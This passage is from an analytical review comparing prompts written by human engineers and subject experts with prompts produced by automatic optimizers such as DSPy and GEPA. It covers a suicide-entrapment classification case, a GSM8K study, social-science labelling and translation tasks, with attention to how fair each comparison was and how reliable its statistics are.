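Schulhoff and colleagues later decided that the rule about explicit statements was a mistake. Clinical experts who had read the posts found that people can express entrapment indirectly and subtly. The engineer had derived a general rule from one post and a conversation with the model, and an expert on suicide could probably have corrected him quickly.

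The rule also served the wrong goal. A tool for finding people at risk should miss as few as possible, and the researchers note that F1 is probably a poor measure of this because it weights precision and recall equally. The engineer's first prompt found every entrapment post in the development set. His best prompt scored 13 points higher on F1 but missed about one in seven of those posts, so a crisis service might prefer the first.

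His 20 hours therefore show what an expert in prompting can do with little subject knowledge. Schulhoff and colleagues say the most important lesson of the exercise is that prompt engineers should work with people who understand the subject. A clinician with the same 121 posts might have written a quite different prompt.

### The DSPy run

DSPy started from a program that contained the description of entrapment and had the model reason before answering. The researchers used the optimizer that combines bootstrapped demonstrations with random search, at its default settings. Over 16 iterations, it tried different sets of labelled posts and model-written demonstrations to maximize F1 on the same development posts.

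The best resulting prompt had 15 labelled posts without reasoning and one demonstration with reasoning. It didn't include the email or the explicitness rule. On the test set, it had a precision of 0.385, a recall of 0.952 and an F1 of 0.548.

DSPy's test score is 2 points above the engineer's 0.53, but 0.53 is a development score, measured on the same posts he had used to select the prompt. A fair comparison would use his prompts' test scores, which the survey shows only as bars in a chart, without numbers. According to the text, DSPy's prompt did "much better" on the test set than the engineer's, and his version with twenty explained posts did worse there than the one with ten. DSPy's lead on the test set was therefore probably well over 2 points.

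### Which prompt scored 0.548

The chart shows two DSPy prompts, one from the optimizer's default behaviour and one with slight manual changes. The survey reports 0.548 for the "best resulting prompt" but doesn't specify which of the two this was.

The prompt that scored 0.548 was probably the edited one. In the workshop, Schulhoff ranked DSPy's prompt with a colleague's edits highest, DSPy's unedited prompt second, and the hand-written prompts lowest. If the edited prompt did score 0.548, the unedited one scored less. A December 2024 summary of the survey by Schulhoff and colleagues also attributes the top score to the edited prompt, though it gives the score as "nearly 0.6".

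The unedited prompt also beat the engineer's, so the edits don't change the ranking. But the only exact test score in the case study is probably for a prompt that a person had improved, so it shouldn't count as the result of automation alone.

### Twenty posts found and one missed

The published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the prompt's results on the 100 test posts. A recall of 0.952 fits 20 posts found out of 21. Other fractions, such as 40 out of 42, also round to 0.952, but with a precision of 0.385 the prompt would then have flagged 104 posts, more than there were. With 20 correct flags, that precision means 52 flags in total, 32 of them false alarms.

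| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Entrapment | 20 | 1 |
| No entrapment | 32 | 47 |

F1 is twice the number of posts found, divided by that doubled number plus all the errors. This gives 40/(40 + 32 + 1), or 0.548, which matches the published score.

The prompt classified 67 of the 100 posts correctly. A program that never flagged anything would classify 79 correctly but would find nobody at risk, so accuracy is a poor measure here. A program that flagged every post would have an F1 of 42/121, or 0.35. On the 97 development posts in the logged run, flagging everything would have scored 0.36, so the engineer's first prompt, at 0.40, was only a little better than that baseline.

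Few posts showed entrapment, so each one has a large effect on the F1. If DSPy's prompt had missed one more, its F1 would have been 0.528, and if it had found all 21, 0.568. For a new sample of 100 posts, the standard error of the F1 is about 0.07, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.69. A paired comparison would be more precise, but the survey doesn't report which posts each prompt got right, so readers can't calculate the probability that DSPy's lead was due to chance.

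### How even the match was

This comparison is much more even than those in the APE, OPRO and DSPy papers, because both sides had the same labelled posts, the same description and the same score to maximize.

| | Engineer | DSPy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled posts available | 121 | The same 121 |
| Candidates scored | 18 versions | 16 iterations |
| Working time | About 20 hours | Not recorded for setup and editing |
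| Background material | Description, spoken briefing, email | Description |
| Help from models | Explanations of labels | Model-written demonstrations |
| Target model | GPT-4-32K | gpt-4-0125-preview |

DSPy and the engineer also did a similar amount of selection. Many of the engineer's 47 steps were trials on a single post, and most were not full tests. If DSPy scored one candidate on all 121 posts in each iteration, it used about 1,900 rollouts for scoring, roughly as many as the engineer's 18 versions took. DSPy therefore didn't win by testing hundreds of prompts, as APE and OPRO could.

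The engineer had the advantage in most other respects, since he spent far more time, had more background material, and could read the posts and investigate errors. By Dodge and colleagues' reasoning about unequal budgets, the case study is therefore better evidence for the optimizer than a win over a single untested draft would be.

However, the engineer and DSPy changed different parts of the prompt. The engineer changed the instructions, the background material and the format of the demonstrations, but he took his demonstrations from the first ten or twenty posts in the file. He tried reordering them, but the case study doesn't mention him trying a different set. DSPy left the description alone and mainly searched over which posts to include. In Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations helped far more than new instructions on average, so DSPy may have won because it searched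 over demonstrations. A person could do the same by drawing several random sets of posts and keeping the best, which takes a few lines of code and no writing skill.

The most serious flaw is that the target models differed. The engineer had developed his prompts on GPT-4-32K after GPT-4 Turbo kept giving advice, while the DSPy run used gpt-4-0125-preview, a later version of GPT-4 Turbo. This difference could account for some or all of DSPy's lead, or it could have made the lead smaller. Schulhoff and colleagues warn that prompts are sensitive to the specific model.

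Testing the engineer's best prompt on the newer model would have taken only 100 rollouts, but he hadn't tuned it for that model, so the test would have put him at a disadvantage. It would be fairer to run DSPy again on GPT-4-32K and test both prompts there.

Even with matching models, the comparison would cover only one engineer and one optimizer run on one task. The task also suited DSPy, because it had a yes-or-no answer and existing labels. On the Latent Space podcast, Schulhoff cautioned that such optimizers need correct answers to score against, which makes them hard to use for open-ended writing.

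### The ten minutes

People often summarize the case study as 20 hours of human work against 10 minutes of DSPy. The survey reports the 20 hours but gives no time for DSPy. The 10-minute figure comes from the engineer, who said on the Latent Space podcast, "DSPy beat me in 10 minutes." The December 2024 summary also says that DSPy generated its prompt in 10 minutes.

The figure is first-hand, but it probably covers only the optimizer's run and not the time a person spent writing the program and the metric. The summary mentions the adjustments to the prompt separately. But the engineer's 20 hours include getting to know the data, finding a model that would answer and working out how to read its replies. Neither figure includes the time coders spent labelling 221 posts, though both sides needed those labels.

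Even on a generous estimate of two hours for setting up DSPy and editing the prompt, it would have taken a tenth of the engineer's time. For a developer who already has labels, this saving in time is better supported than the claim that DSPy's prompt was more accurate, because it doesn't depend on a small number of test posts or on which version of GPT-4 each side used.

### Automation with human revision

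Schulhoff and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of how an experienced engineer works, not as an empirical contribution to solving the problem. They see "significant promise" in automated methods but conclude that combining automation with human revision worked best.

That conclusion rests on a single edited prompt that did better than the unedited one on 100 posts. The survey describes the edits only as slight, and doesn't say how long they took or how many versions the colleague tried. If the colleague chose among versions by their test scores, part of the improvement would be luck. Still, the result suggests that editing an optimizer's prompt is a more efficient use of an expert's time than writing one from scratch. The engineer wrote prompts for 20 hours before DSPy ran, while the colleague started from DSPy's finished prompt and needed only small changes to reach the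 best score in the study.

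## People and optimizers working from the same data

The engineer in the entrapment study had the same 121 labelled posts as DSPy. Other researchers have compared people with optimizers on shared data, or let people choose among several prompts of their own. Their data ranged from two or three labelled tweets to 1,000 examples per category, so the results also show how the number of labelled examples affects each side. Most of these studies used target models that are years out of date.

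### With eight examples of each kind

*Revisiting Automated Prompting* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), by a different group from APE's designers, questioned the common belief that automatically designed prompts perform better than manual ones. The target model was RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019 that fills in blanks and can't follow instructions. A prompt for it consists of a template, such as "It was ___." after a film review, and a word for each category, such as "good" and "bad". The label is the category whose word the model rates most likely to fill the blank.

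For each task, the researchers kept the best of four to six manual prompts from earlier papers and a public collection. They compared these prompts with two programs that use gradient-based search, a method of calculating from the model's internals which changes would make the right answers more probable. AutoPrompt adds ten tokens to the input and picks its own answer words. Differential Prompt converts the manual prompt into numbers and adjusts them in small steps, so the result is no longer readable text.

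Every method received the same number of training examples per category, and the same number again for validation. The researchers also fine-tuned the model's weights on these examples in every condition, so the scores don't reflect the prompts alone. The table averages the scores over six tasks, such as judging reviews, detecting spam and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some scores are accuracies and others are F1, all in per cent.

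| Examples per category | Fine-tuning without a prompt | AutoPrompt | Differential Prompt | Manual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.3 | 42.8 | 58.4 | 56.3 |
| 16 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 65.6 | 69.6 |
| 100 | 74.5 | 63.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 |
| 1,000 | 85.2 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.8 |

Manual prompts scored highest in 13 of the 24 combinations of task and data size. They led AutoPrompt by 13 to 17 points with up to 100 examples per category, but by only 4 with 1,000.

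AutoPrompt's answer words suggest why it needed so much data. A person writing a prompt to classify film reviews can pick "bad" and "good" without seeing any reviews, but AutoPrompt had to learn from examples which words stand for a bad and a good review. With eight examples of each, it chose "impunity" and "ASHINGTON", a fragment of "Washington". With 1,000, it chose "worse" and "Excellent".

Differential Prompt, which had a human starting point, did better than the manual prompts on three of the six tasks with eight examples per category. AutoPrompt therefore lacked prior knowledge of the task, which a person can supply through the seed prompt. Modern optimizers get much of that knowledge from the language model that writes their candidate prompts, so AutoPrompt's failures are mostly of historical interest.

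The data were not quite equal. The researchers chose each manual prompt using 16 examples per category, then used the same prompt in the comparison with eight, where it had the benefit of extra data. The main results for 16 examples also include the scores used to choose the manual prompts, which inflates their results at that size. But Zhou, Zhao and colleagues tried only a handful of simple prompts, and acknowledge that there may be a lot of room to improve them.

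### Sixty cheerful messages

A year later, Battle and Gollapudi (2024), two researchers at the software company VMware, used newer models and gave the human side more tries. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, they tested whether "positive thinking" in a prompt helps a model solve GSM8K word problems. They combined openers such as "You are an expert mathematician", short task descriptions and closers such as "This will be fun!" into 60 system messages (standing instructions placed before the question). They tested these on three open models from 2023, Mistral-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B. The results below are for prompts that also told the model to reason step by step.

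They then had each model improve its own prompt with a DSPy optimizer. The optimizer worked from 10, 25, 50 or 100 questions, and the researchers evaluated its prompt on an equal number of other questions. But they picked the best of the 60 hand-written messages by ranking them all on the evaluation questions, which the optimizer could not use.

Battle and Gollapudi ran each side's best prompt on both sets of questions and averaged the two scores. By that average, the optimizer won 8 of the 12 comparisons, tied 2 and lost 2. They concluded that automatically optimized prompts perform and generalize better.

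The average is hard to interpret because each side had used one of the two sets to choose its prompt. If we count only the set that each side had not used, the optimizer wins 8 comparisons, ties 1 and loses 3, with all three losses on Mistral-7B. But the two sides' prompts are then scored on different questions. With 100 questions, the chosen hand-written messages scored 20 to 31 points lower on the optimizer's set than on the evaluation set. Choosing the best message can't account for such a drop, because the best of the 60 was less than 4 points above their average. Harder questions don't explain it well either, because the optimizer's own prompts did about equally well on both sets. The paper does not explain the drop.

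Averaging all 60 messages is a cleaner way to use the published scores because it involves no selection. The average comes from the same evaluation questions that the optimizer hadn't seen. The table gives the accuracy on those questions, averaged over the three models.

| Questions in each set | No system message | Average of the 60 messages | DSPy optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.0% | 45.4% | 36.7% |
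| 25 | 45.3% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| 50 | 46.0% | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| 100 | 48.3% | 50.6% | 48.3% |

At every size, the optimizer's prompts did worse than the average hand-written message and no better than an empty one. The larger sets include the smaller ones, so the four results are not independent, and a 2-point difference on 100 questions could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign of the optimizer's advantage on questions that neither side had used for selection.

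For example, Llama2-70B used 50 questions to produce the paper's best-known prompt, which combined a system message telling the model to "plot a course through this turbulence" with an answer that began as a Star Trek captain's log. The prompt scored 66% on the questions used to optimize it but 52% on the evaluation questions, where the model scored 60% with no system message.

The human side of the comparison was still weak. The 60 messages were written to test a curious idea, and Battle and Gollapudi themselves describe such phrases as seemingly worthless. Nobody read the model's errors or tried to explain how to solve the problems. The search also took 6,000 rollouts per model for the largest set, and ran for days on the largest model. The paper doesn't report how many rollouts DSPy used.

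### Beating the best of five

The result of a comparison with one human prompt depends heavily on which prompt the researchers happened to write. *Revisiting Automated Prompting* tested four manual prompts for classifying hateful and offensive tweets. With 16 examples per category, the manual prompts scored 36.8, 39.8, 40.3 and 46.7, an average of 40.9. AutoPrompt scored 42.5, higher than three of the four, but the researchers compared it with the best one, which scored 4 points more.

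Beating the best of several human-written prompts is stronger evidence for an optimizer than beating a single one, because it shows that the optimizer improved on what people would get by writing a few prompts and picking the best.

*Prompt Selection Matters* (Abraham, Arnal and Marie, 2025) makes it possible to check both kinds of win. The researchers wrote five prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, on each of seven social science labelling tasks. One prompt was a minimal instruction, and another added an explanation of the categories. The other three added examples, a request to play a political analyst, or a request to reason before answering. The researchers took these techniques from published guides and don't describe revising the prompts based on scores.

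Their optimizer started from a simple instruction and asked a model to rephrase it without changing its meaning. It scored each generation of eight prompts on 400 labelled texts, kept the best two, and had the model write three new versions of each. Over 15 generations, this produced 92 different prompts and took up to 48,000 rollouts per task. The researchers then tested the winning prompt on the remaining texts.

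The table gives F1 scores in per cent. This type of F1 equals accuracy when each text has exactly one label.

| Task | Minimal prompt | Average of five | Best of five | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in tweets | 57.0 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 62.5 |
| Emotion in tweets | 78.7 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| Sentiment of English tweets | 60.5 | 66.2 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Offensive language in tweets | 71.4 | 75.6 | 80.6 | 75.0 |
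| Sentiment of tweets in eight languages | 67.1 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| Political leaning of news articles | 52.8 | 49.6 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Liberal or conservative Reddit posts | 73.3 | 72.8 | 73.9 | 74.4 |
| Average | 65.8 | 67.4 | 70.2 | 69.5 |

If Abraham and colleagues had written only the minimal prompt, the optimizer would have won on all seven tasks, by almost 4 points on average. Against the best of the five human prompts, it won on four tasks, came second on one, and finished near the middle of the human prompts on the other two. Three of its four wins were by less than a point. The fourth was on news articles, where it led by 2.6 points, and that is the only task where the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

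Averaged over the tasks, the best human prompts scored slightly higher than the optimizer's. This comparison somewhat favors the human prompts, because picking the best of five by their test scores partly rewards luck. If a person had instead run the five prompts on the optimizer's 400 texts and kept the winner for each task, the best-of-fifty formula predicts, from the spread of the five prompts' scores, that the winners would have averaged about 69.5%. That is the same as the optimizer's average, but it would have taken 2,000 rollouts per task instead of up to 48,000.

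The two sides also succeeded on different tasks because of the design. The optimizer could only rephrase, so it couldn't add a definition. On offensive language, the human prompts that explained the category or asked for a political analyst's view scored about 80%, while the optimizer's one-sentence prompt scored 75%. For hate speech, the human explanation mentioned attacks on women and immigrants, the targets the dataset covers, and rephrasing could not have added that detail. But on news articles, the longer explanations lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and the optimizer did best with a short request to identify whether the text "belongs to the left, center, or right categories".

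### Revising without a score

All these studies had enough labelled text to tell good prompts from bad ones, but people often start without any labels. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) studied that situation, first with people and then with DSPy.

The researchers recruited 20 participants, nearly all graduate students. Most used language models daily, but only five had used one to label data, so they were experienced users but not experts in prompting. Each participant wrote a prompt to make GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale as the participant would. Working in a spreadsheet, they read the labels their prompt produced for 10 or 50 tweets and revised it at least four times. They could correct labels and add tweets to the prompt as demonstrations, but they never saw an accuracy score. Afterward, each participant labelled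 50 new tweets, and the researchers used those labels to score all of that person's prompts.

After four revisions, 9 participants' prompts were more accurate than their first, 10 were less accurate and 1 was equally accurate. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.3%. With only 50 test tweets per person, many of the individual changes could be noise, but the revisions didn't produce a large, dependable gain.

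The participants didn't notice when their prompts failed to improve. On average, they rated the tool 6.4 on a seven-point scale for helping them improve their prompts. Six out of 10 participants who read 50 tweets per round improved their prompts, compared with 3 out of 10 who read only 10 tweets. Those who read 10 were somewhat more satisfied with their results, though the groups are too small to rule out chance for either difference.

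He and colleagues then gave DSPy the labelled tweets that each participant had added to the prompt, an average of about 2.5 by the first revision and 11 by the end. They tried four methods. The simplest used a generic DSPy prompt with demonstrations from the whole session, so it has the same score throughout. The other three started from the participant's current prompt. One bootstrapped demonstrations, COPRO rewrote the instructions, and MIPRO did both. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. Before any revision, participants' prompts scored 54.2.

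| Stage | Labels | Participant | Generic prompt | Bootstrapping | COPRO | MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First revision | 2.5 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 52.6 | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| Second revision | 4.8 | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Third revision | 7.3 | 54.9 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 54.4 | 54.7 |
| Fourth revision | 10.0 | 55.3 | 53.3 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| End of session | 11.1 | 54.6 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 52.8 | 52.8 |

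No method consistently improved on the participants. An average over 1,000 ratings has a standard error of at least 1.6 points, so most of the results in the table are consistent with the participants and the optimizers performing equally well. COPRO got the highest score, 56.5%, when there were fewest labels, which suggests that the score reflects chance more than learning from the labels.

Participants and DSPy used the same labels but had different information. By the fourth revision, participants had seen the model's output for at least 40 tweets, while DSPy had only the ten or so tweets they had chosen to keep. DSPy also started from the participants' prompts in three of the four methods. The result is closer to a tie than to a win for people, and neither side had a way to measure progress. Having so few examples also put MIPRO at a disadvantage, since He and colleagues note that DSPy's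 documentation recommends it for 300 examples or more.

People and optimizers both improved with a few more labels. *Promptimizer* (2025) describes a system of the same name that groups a prompt's errors by cause and proposes revisions for the user to choose from. In its study, 16 social-media users, mostly graduate students, built filters for YouTube comments. Each person labelled 20 comments for writing the first filter, 80 for checking it and 100 for testing. The users then revised their first filters in three rounds with the system's help. ProTeGi, an optimizer that has a model describe and correct a prompt's flaws, started from the same filters and made three rounds of revisions on its own.

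The first filter had an average F1 of 0.710. The users' revisions raised it to 0.756 and ProTeGi's raised it to 0.749, but the difference between the two was not significant. The users and ProTeGi had roughly the same number of labels and revisions, but the users chose among revisions that a model had written, so they acted more as editors than as authors. All 16 users preferred to be involved, even though they found it mentally demanding.

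### How many labels an optimizer needs

An optimizer with very few labeled examples can even make a prompt worse. In *MAGE* (2026), a study of optimizers for systems with several prompts, GEPA worked from 30 training examples. Its prompts scored 34.0% on the test, while the seed prompt scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but a 28-point drop is far too large to be explained by the small test size. The rewritten prompts probably included details of the 30 examples that didn't apply to other questions.

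Selection also fails when there are too few examples to separate good prompts from bad ones. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports on two versions of a set of prompts for checking whether claims have support. Both got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by 8.3 points on 120 new examples. The standard error of a score on 24 examples is almost 10 points, so a tie is weak evidence that the two versions perform equally well. A person comparing two drafts on 24 examples has the same problem, but can at least read both drafts and reject one that makes no sense.

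Both AutoPrompt and the optimizer of Battle and Gollapudi came closer to the human prompts with more labels, though not steadily. In newer experiments, going beyond about 50 examples helped little. When Xiao and colleagues increased GEPA's labelled examples from 50 to 100, its F1 rose only from 0.296 to 0.299 in one set of results and from 0.346 to 0.347 in another. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* gave a simple error-driven optimizer 100, 200 and 300 examples, with GPT-4o-mini as both target and optimizer model. Average accuracy over six tasks was 74.1%, 74.3% and 74.0%, compared with 74.5% for the hand-written prompt the optimizer started from.

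With at most three rounds, the optimizer may have had too few tries to make use of the extra labels. The labels were useful in the hand-written prompt, where accuracy rose to between 76.9% and 77.8% when the researchers included all the examples as demonstrations. It reached 78.3% when they included the five examples most similar to each question, chosen from 300. The best methods on each task did not differ significantly, so these rankings are uncertain. But anyone with 300 labelled examples can paste them into a prompt without an optimizer, and a comparison at equal data should include that option.

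### Labels that people change their minds about

An optimizer treats its labels as correct, which can be a serious limitation on subjective tasks. In *Prompting in the Dark*, the participants' ratings agreed with the dataset's official labels only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with each other was 0.25. An optimizer that used the official labels would therefore have learned a standard different from the participants' own.

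People's labels can also go out of date. Some users in the *Promptimizer* experiment changed their minds about comments while revising their filters, and complained that automatic optimization reinforced their old labels. A person can correct such a label. However, participants had labelled the test comments before they started revising, so a filter that followed a changed opinion could score lower. The tie in F1 may therefore understate how well the users' filters matched what they wanted by the end.

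Labels may also drift towards the model's own answers. In He and colleagues' study, participants who could read GPT-4o's explanations agreed with each other more than those who couldn't (0.33 against 0.19). The researchers suspect that the explanations led people to adopt the model's view. An optimizer that learned from such labels would partly reward the model for what it already did.

He and colleagues recommend labelling 50 to 100 items before writing any prompts. The labels give a person a score to work towards and an optimizer data to search with. Labelling can also improve the prompt directly, as it did in a project on Finnish history.

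Laato, Schroderus and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Integration Through Participation*, wanted a model to classify the hobbies and clubs mentioned in interviews with wartime evacuees. Two subject experts and two machine-learning specialists labelled five rounds of 50 items. After each round they refined their guidelines on questions such as how to tell administrative organizations from political ones. With minimal editing, those guidelines became the prompt. Mistral-Large, an open model from 2024, reached an F1 of 74.6% with this prompt on 50 further items. The human annotators averaged 80.7% when the researchers compared each with the other three.

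The researchers then asked two stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to improve the prompt. For each of five splits of the data, each model saw the errors on 20 labelled items and wrote two new versions. Only 7 of the 20 rewritten prompts did better than the original on the 30 held-out items. Those 7 gained about 4 points on average. Laato and colleagues point out that this average overestimates the benefit of rewriting, because it leaves out the prompts that didn't improve.

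They take this as a sign that the annotators' instructions were already clear enough. But the human side had a large advantage. Four people had worked through 250 items together, while the models were given only 20 and could not test their drafts and keep the best. Giving an optimizer the 250 items would have made the data more equal, but the annotators had labelled most of them under earlier versions of the guidelines, so many labels would have needed checking first.

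## Clinicians' and translation professionals' prompts against optimizers

The engineer in the entrapment study was skilled in prompting but knew little about suicide. Few researchers have tested the opposite case, in which subject experts write the prompts and the optimizer has plenty of data. The largest such test, *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question* (Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk, 2026), comes from the translation company Smartling. It compared prompts by translation professionals with prompts that GEPA wrote using well over a thousand labelled examples per task. The results were mostly close, and each side was better at some things.

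### Three translation tasks

One task was terminology insertion, which means correcting a translation so that it uses the terms in a given glossary. This took judgment because a program had selected the glossary entries by matching word stems, and some didn't fit. For "Start with lexical search", it selected an entry for the German verb "suchen", although "search" is a noun there. Another task was translation from English into ten languages, with a glossary, a style guide or a similar past translation for some texts. In quality assessment, the model had to decide whether a translation contained an error and, if so, assign the error one of 15 types and one of three severity levels.

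For each task, the researchers tested an expert prompt without demonstrations, a minimal DSPy signature, and the same signature after GEPA had rewritten its instructions. They used five target models. For each one, a larger or stronger model from the same family read the errors and wrote the revisions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did this for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Professional linguists supplied the correct answers. The researchers used 20% of the examples for training, 40% for validation and 40% for testing. The test sets had roughly 1,000 to 1,250 examples, which left about 1,500 to 1,900 per task for GEPA to use in training and validation.

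The researchers tested differences for significance with a paired bootstrap, which redraws the test examples at random 1,000 times and records how often the leading prompt stays ahead. They also corrected for running several tests on each model. In the tables below, an asterisk marks a significant lead over the second-best of the three prompts.

### Close results in translation and terminology

The table gives BLEU scores for translation. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

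| Target model | Expert | Unoptimized signature | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.93 | 58.21 | 59.33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.63 | 55.60 | 56.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.75* | 58.43 | 58.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.81 | 58.42 | 59.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.06 | 48.03 | 47.33 |
| Average | 56.2 | 55.7 | 56.1 |

The expert prompt's 2.2-point lead with Gemini is the only significant difference between expert and optimized prompts in this task. Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues write that manual prompts generally do better on newer models, but that claim is based on only two models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception.

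The other differences weren't significant and could be noise, but that doesn't prove the prompts were equally good. The scores give each language equal weight, and Italian had only 15 test examples, so one Italian text counted as much as eleven Korean ones. There was also little for either side to gain, since even the unoptimized signature came within half a point of the experts' prompts on average, and GEPA added less than half a point to it.

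In terminology insertion, expert and optimized prompts also had similar BLEU scores. When a single prompt handled the whole task, the expert prompts scored higher on three models, GEPA's scored higher on one, and the two tied on the fifth. No gap was larger than 2 points.

GEPA's clearest advantage came when the researchers split the job into three steps, each with its own prompt. On three of the five models, the optimized prompts then got significantly more of the required terms into the translation than the expert prompts did: 91% versus 77% on GPT-4.1-mini, 91% versus 82% on GPT-5.4-mini, and 82% versus 74% on Qwen. GEPA's feedback in this task listed missing terms, so the optimizer had direct information about these errors.

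GEPA probably left some of the "optimized" prompts unchanged. With a single prompt on Gemini and Qwen, all three GEPA runs matched the unoptimized signature to two decimal places on every measure. Most likely, GEPA found nothing better and returned its seed, as it did in most of Liu and colleagues' runs on a tight budget. If so, these comparisons were between two human-written prompts. The signatures also contained some expert knowledge, since they included an instruction to ignore glossary entries that didn't fit.

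### Finding errors and describing them

Scores for expert-written and GEPA-optimized prompts differed most on quality assessment. The table gives F1 scores for detecting errors and for naming their type when a single prompt did both.

| Target model | Detection: expert | Detection: unoptimized | Detection: GEPA | Type: expert | Type: unoptimized | Type: GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
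| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60* | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.49* |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.64* | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.51* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60* | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The expert prompts detected errors best on all five models, significantly so on three. GEPA's prompts were better at naming the type of error on four models, significantly so on two. For severity, GEPA's prompts were significantly better on two models and the expert prompts on one.

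The score that GEPA maximized may explain part of this pattern. A wrong verdict on whether a translation contained an error scored 0. Correctly passing an error-free translation scored 1, while correctly flagging a faulty one scored between 0.5 and 1, depending on how well the prompt described the error. GEPA could therefore raise the score with prompts that described errors better, even if they found slightly fewer. Consistent with this, GEPA raised the score for error types on GPT-5.4-mini from 0.33 to 0.49 but lowered detection from 0.53 to 0.49.

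When the researchers split the task into two steps, GEPA optimized detection separately for plain accuracy. Its prompts detected errors better than the experts' two-step prompts on four of the five models, by 6 to 17 points, and all four differences were significant. But the experts' single prompts detected errors better than any optimized prompt, whether one-step or two-step. They beat GEPA's best result by 1 to 9 points, so GEPA's objective can't explain all of the experts' advantage.

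Neither side did well in absolute terms. About 65% of the translations contained an error, so flagging every translation would give an F1 of 2 × 0.65/1.65, or 0.79, for finding faulty ones. If the researchers calculated detection F1 this way, every prompt in the table scored lower than that. If they averaged F1 over faulty and error-free translations, flagging everything would score only about 0.39. The paper doesn't specify which method they used. Overall quality scores based on the detected errors also correlated only weakly with the linguists' scores, at 0.08 to 0.25 across all prompts and models.

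### What each side had to work with

Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is asymmetric. GEPA searched over the linguists' answers, while experts in principle need no labelled data and rely on their knowledge and repeated refinement. That describes experts in general, and the paper doesn't report how many hours the experts spent on these particular prompts, how many revisions they made or which examples they saw. It refers readers to an online repository for the signatures and results but doesn't mention any record there of how the experts worked.

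| | Experts | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Not reported | About 1,500 to 1,900 per task |
| Working time | Not reported | Not reported |
| Revisions | Not reported | Limited by "light" mode |
| Adaptation to each target model | None described | Separate runs |
| Prompts for quality assessment | One for all six languages | One for each language |
| Demonstrations | None | Possible within the instructions |

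The experts are also hard to identify. The trade publication Slator describes the authors as a senior linguistic engineer and two data scientists and says localization experts wrote the prompts, but it doesn't say whether these were the same people.

GEPA's "light" mode, the smallest of its preset budgets, put the optimizer at a disadvantage. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, this mode is designed to produce six candidates and uses about 1,330 scoring calls on a program with two modules and 100 validation examples. The number of calls grows with the validation set because GEPA makes repeated passes over it. With about 1,000 validation examples, a run probably took several thousand scoring calls but made few revisions. Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues chose the mode partly to save computation and partly because they considered it fairer to prompts without demonstrations.

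The experts were at a disadvantage because their prompts had no demonstrations. Demonstrations often help more than new instructions, and a translator could easily have supplied good ones. The experts also wrote one quality-assessment prompt for all six languages, while GEPA wrote one for each. Linguists working on different languages may label errors differently, and GEPA could have learned each language's habits separately, which may account for some of its lead in naming error types. Both sides had handicaps, but nobody measured their sizes, so we can't assume that they cancelled out.

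The way the researchers selected the terminology results also slightly favours GEPA. They ran it with three objectives: BLEU, the amount of editing needed to reach the human version, and ratings by a judge model. For each measure, they then reported the best of the three results on the test set. For GPT-4.1-mini with a single prompt, the reported share of terms came from the run that optimized BLEU, but the reported BLEU score came from one of the other two runs, so no single prompt achieved every score in that row.

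Picking the best of three equally good prompts gives a score that is on average 0.85 standard deviations above their mean. The three objectives gave nearly identical results on three of the five models, so this advantage was usually small. It can't explain gains of 8 to 14 points in the share of terms, but it could hide a narrow expert lead where scores were close. It doesn't affect the translation and quality-assessment results.

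GEPA also used expert labour, in the form of labels from linguists. Labelling the roughly 1,900 examples for quality assessment would take a linguist more than 60 hours at two minutes per translation. The labels included the linguists' comments on errors.

In a March 2026 preprint, Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues warned that comparable performance does not mean equivalent cost. The version published in June omits that sentence and recommends GEPA as a strong default when labelled data is available, although the results tables and abstract are the same in both versions. The abstract says that in translation "each approach wins on different models". This is true of the raw scores, but the significance tests support the differences less strongly than that wording suggests.

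### A physician and two laypeople

An older study gave people and an optimizer the same small set of examples, but its only subject expert was one licensed physician. In *Do Clinicians Know How to Prompt?* (first posted as *Do Physicians Know How to Prompt?*), Yao, Jaafar and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write sections of clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The optimizer, the physician and two people without medical training each adapted the same generic prompt to 14 sections, such as allergies and medications, using five examples per section.

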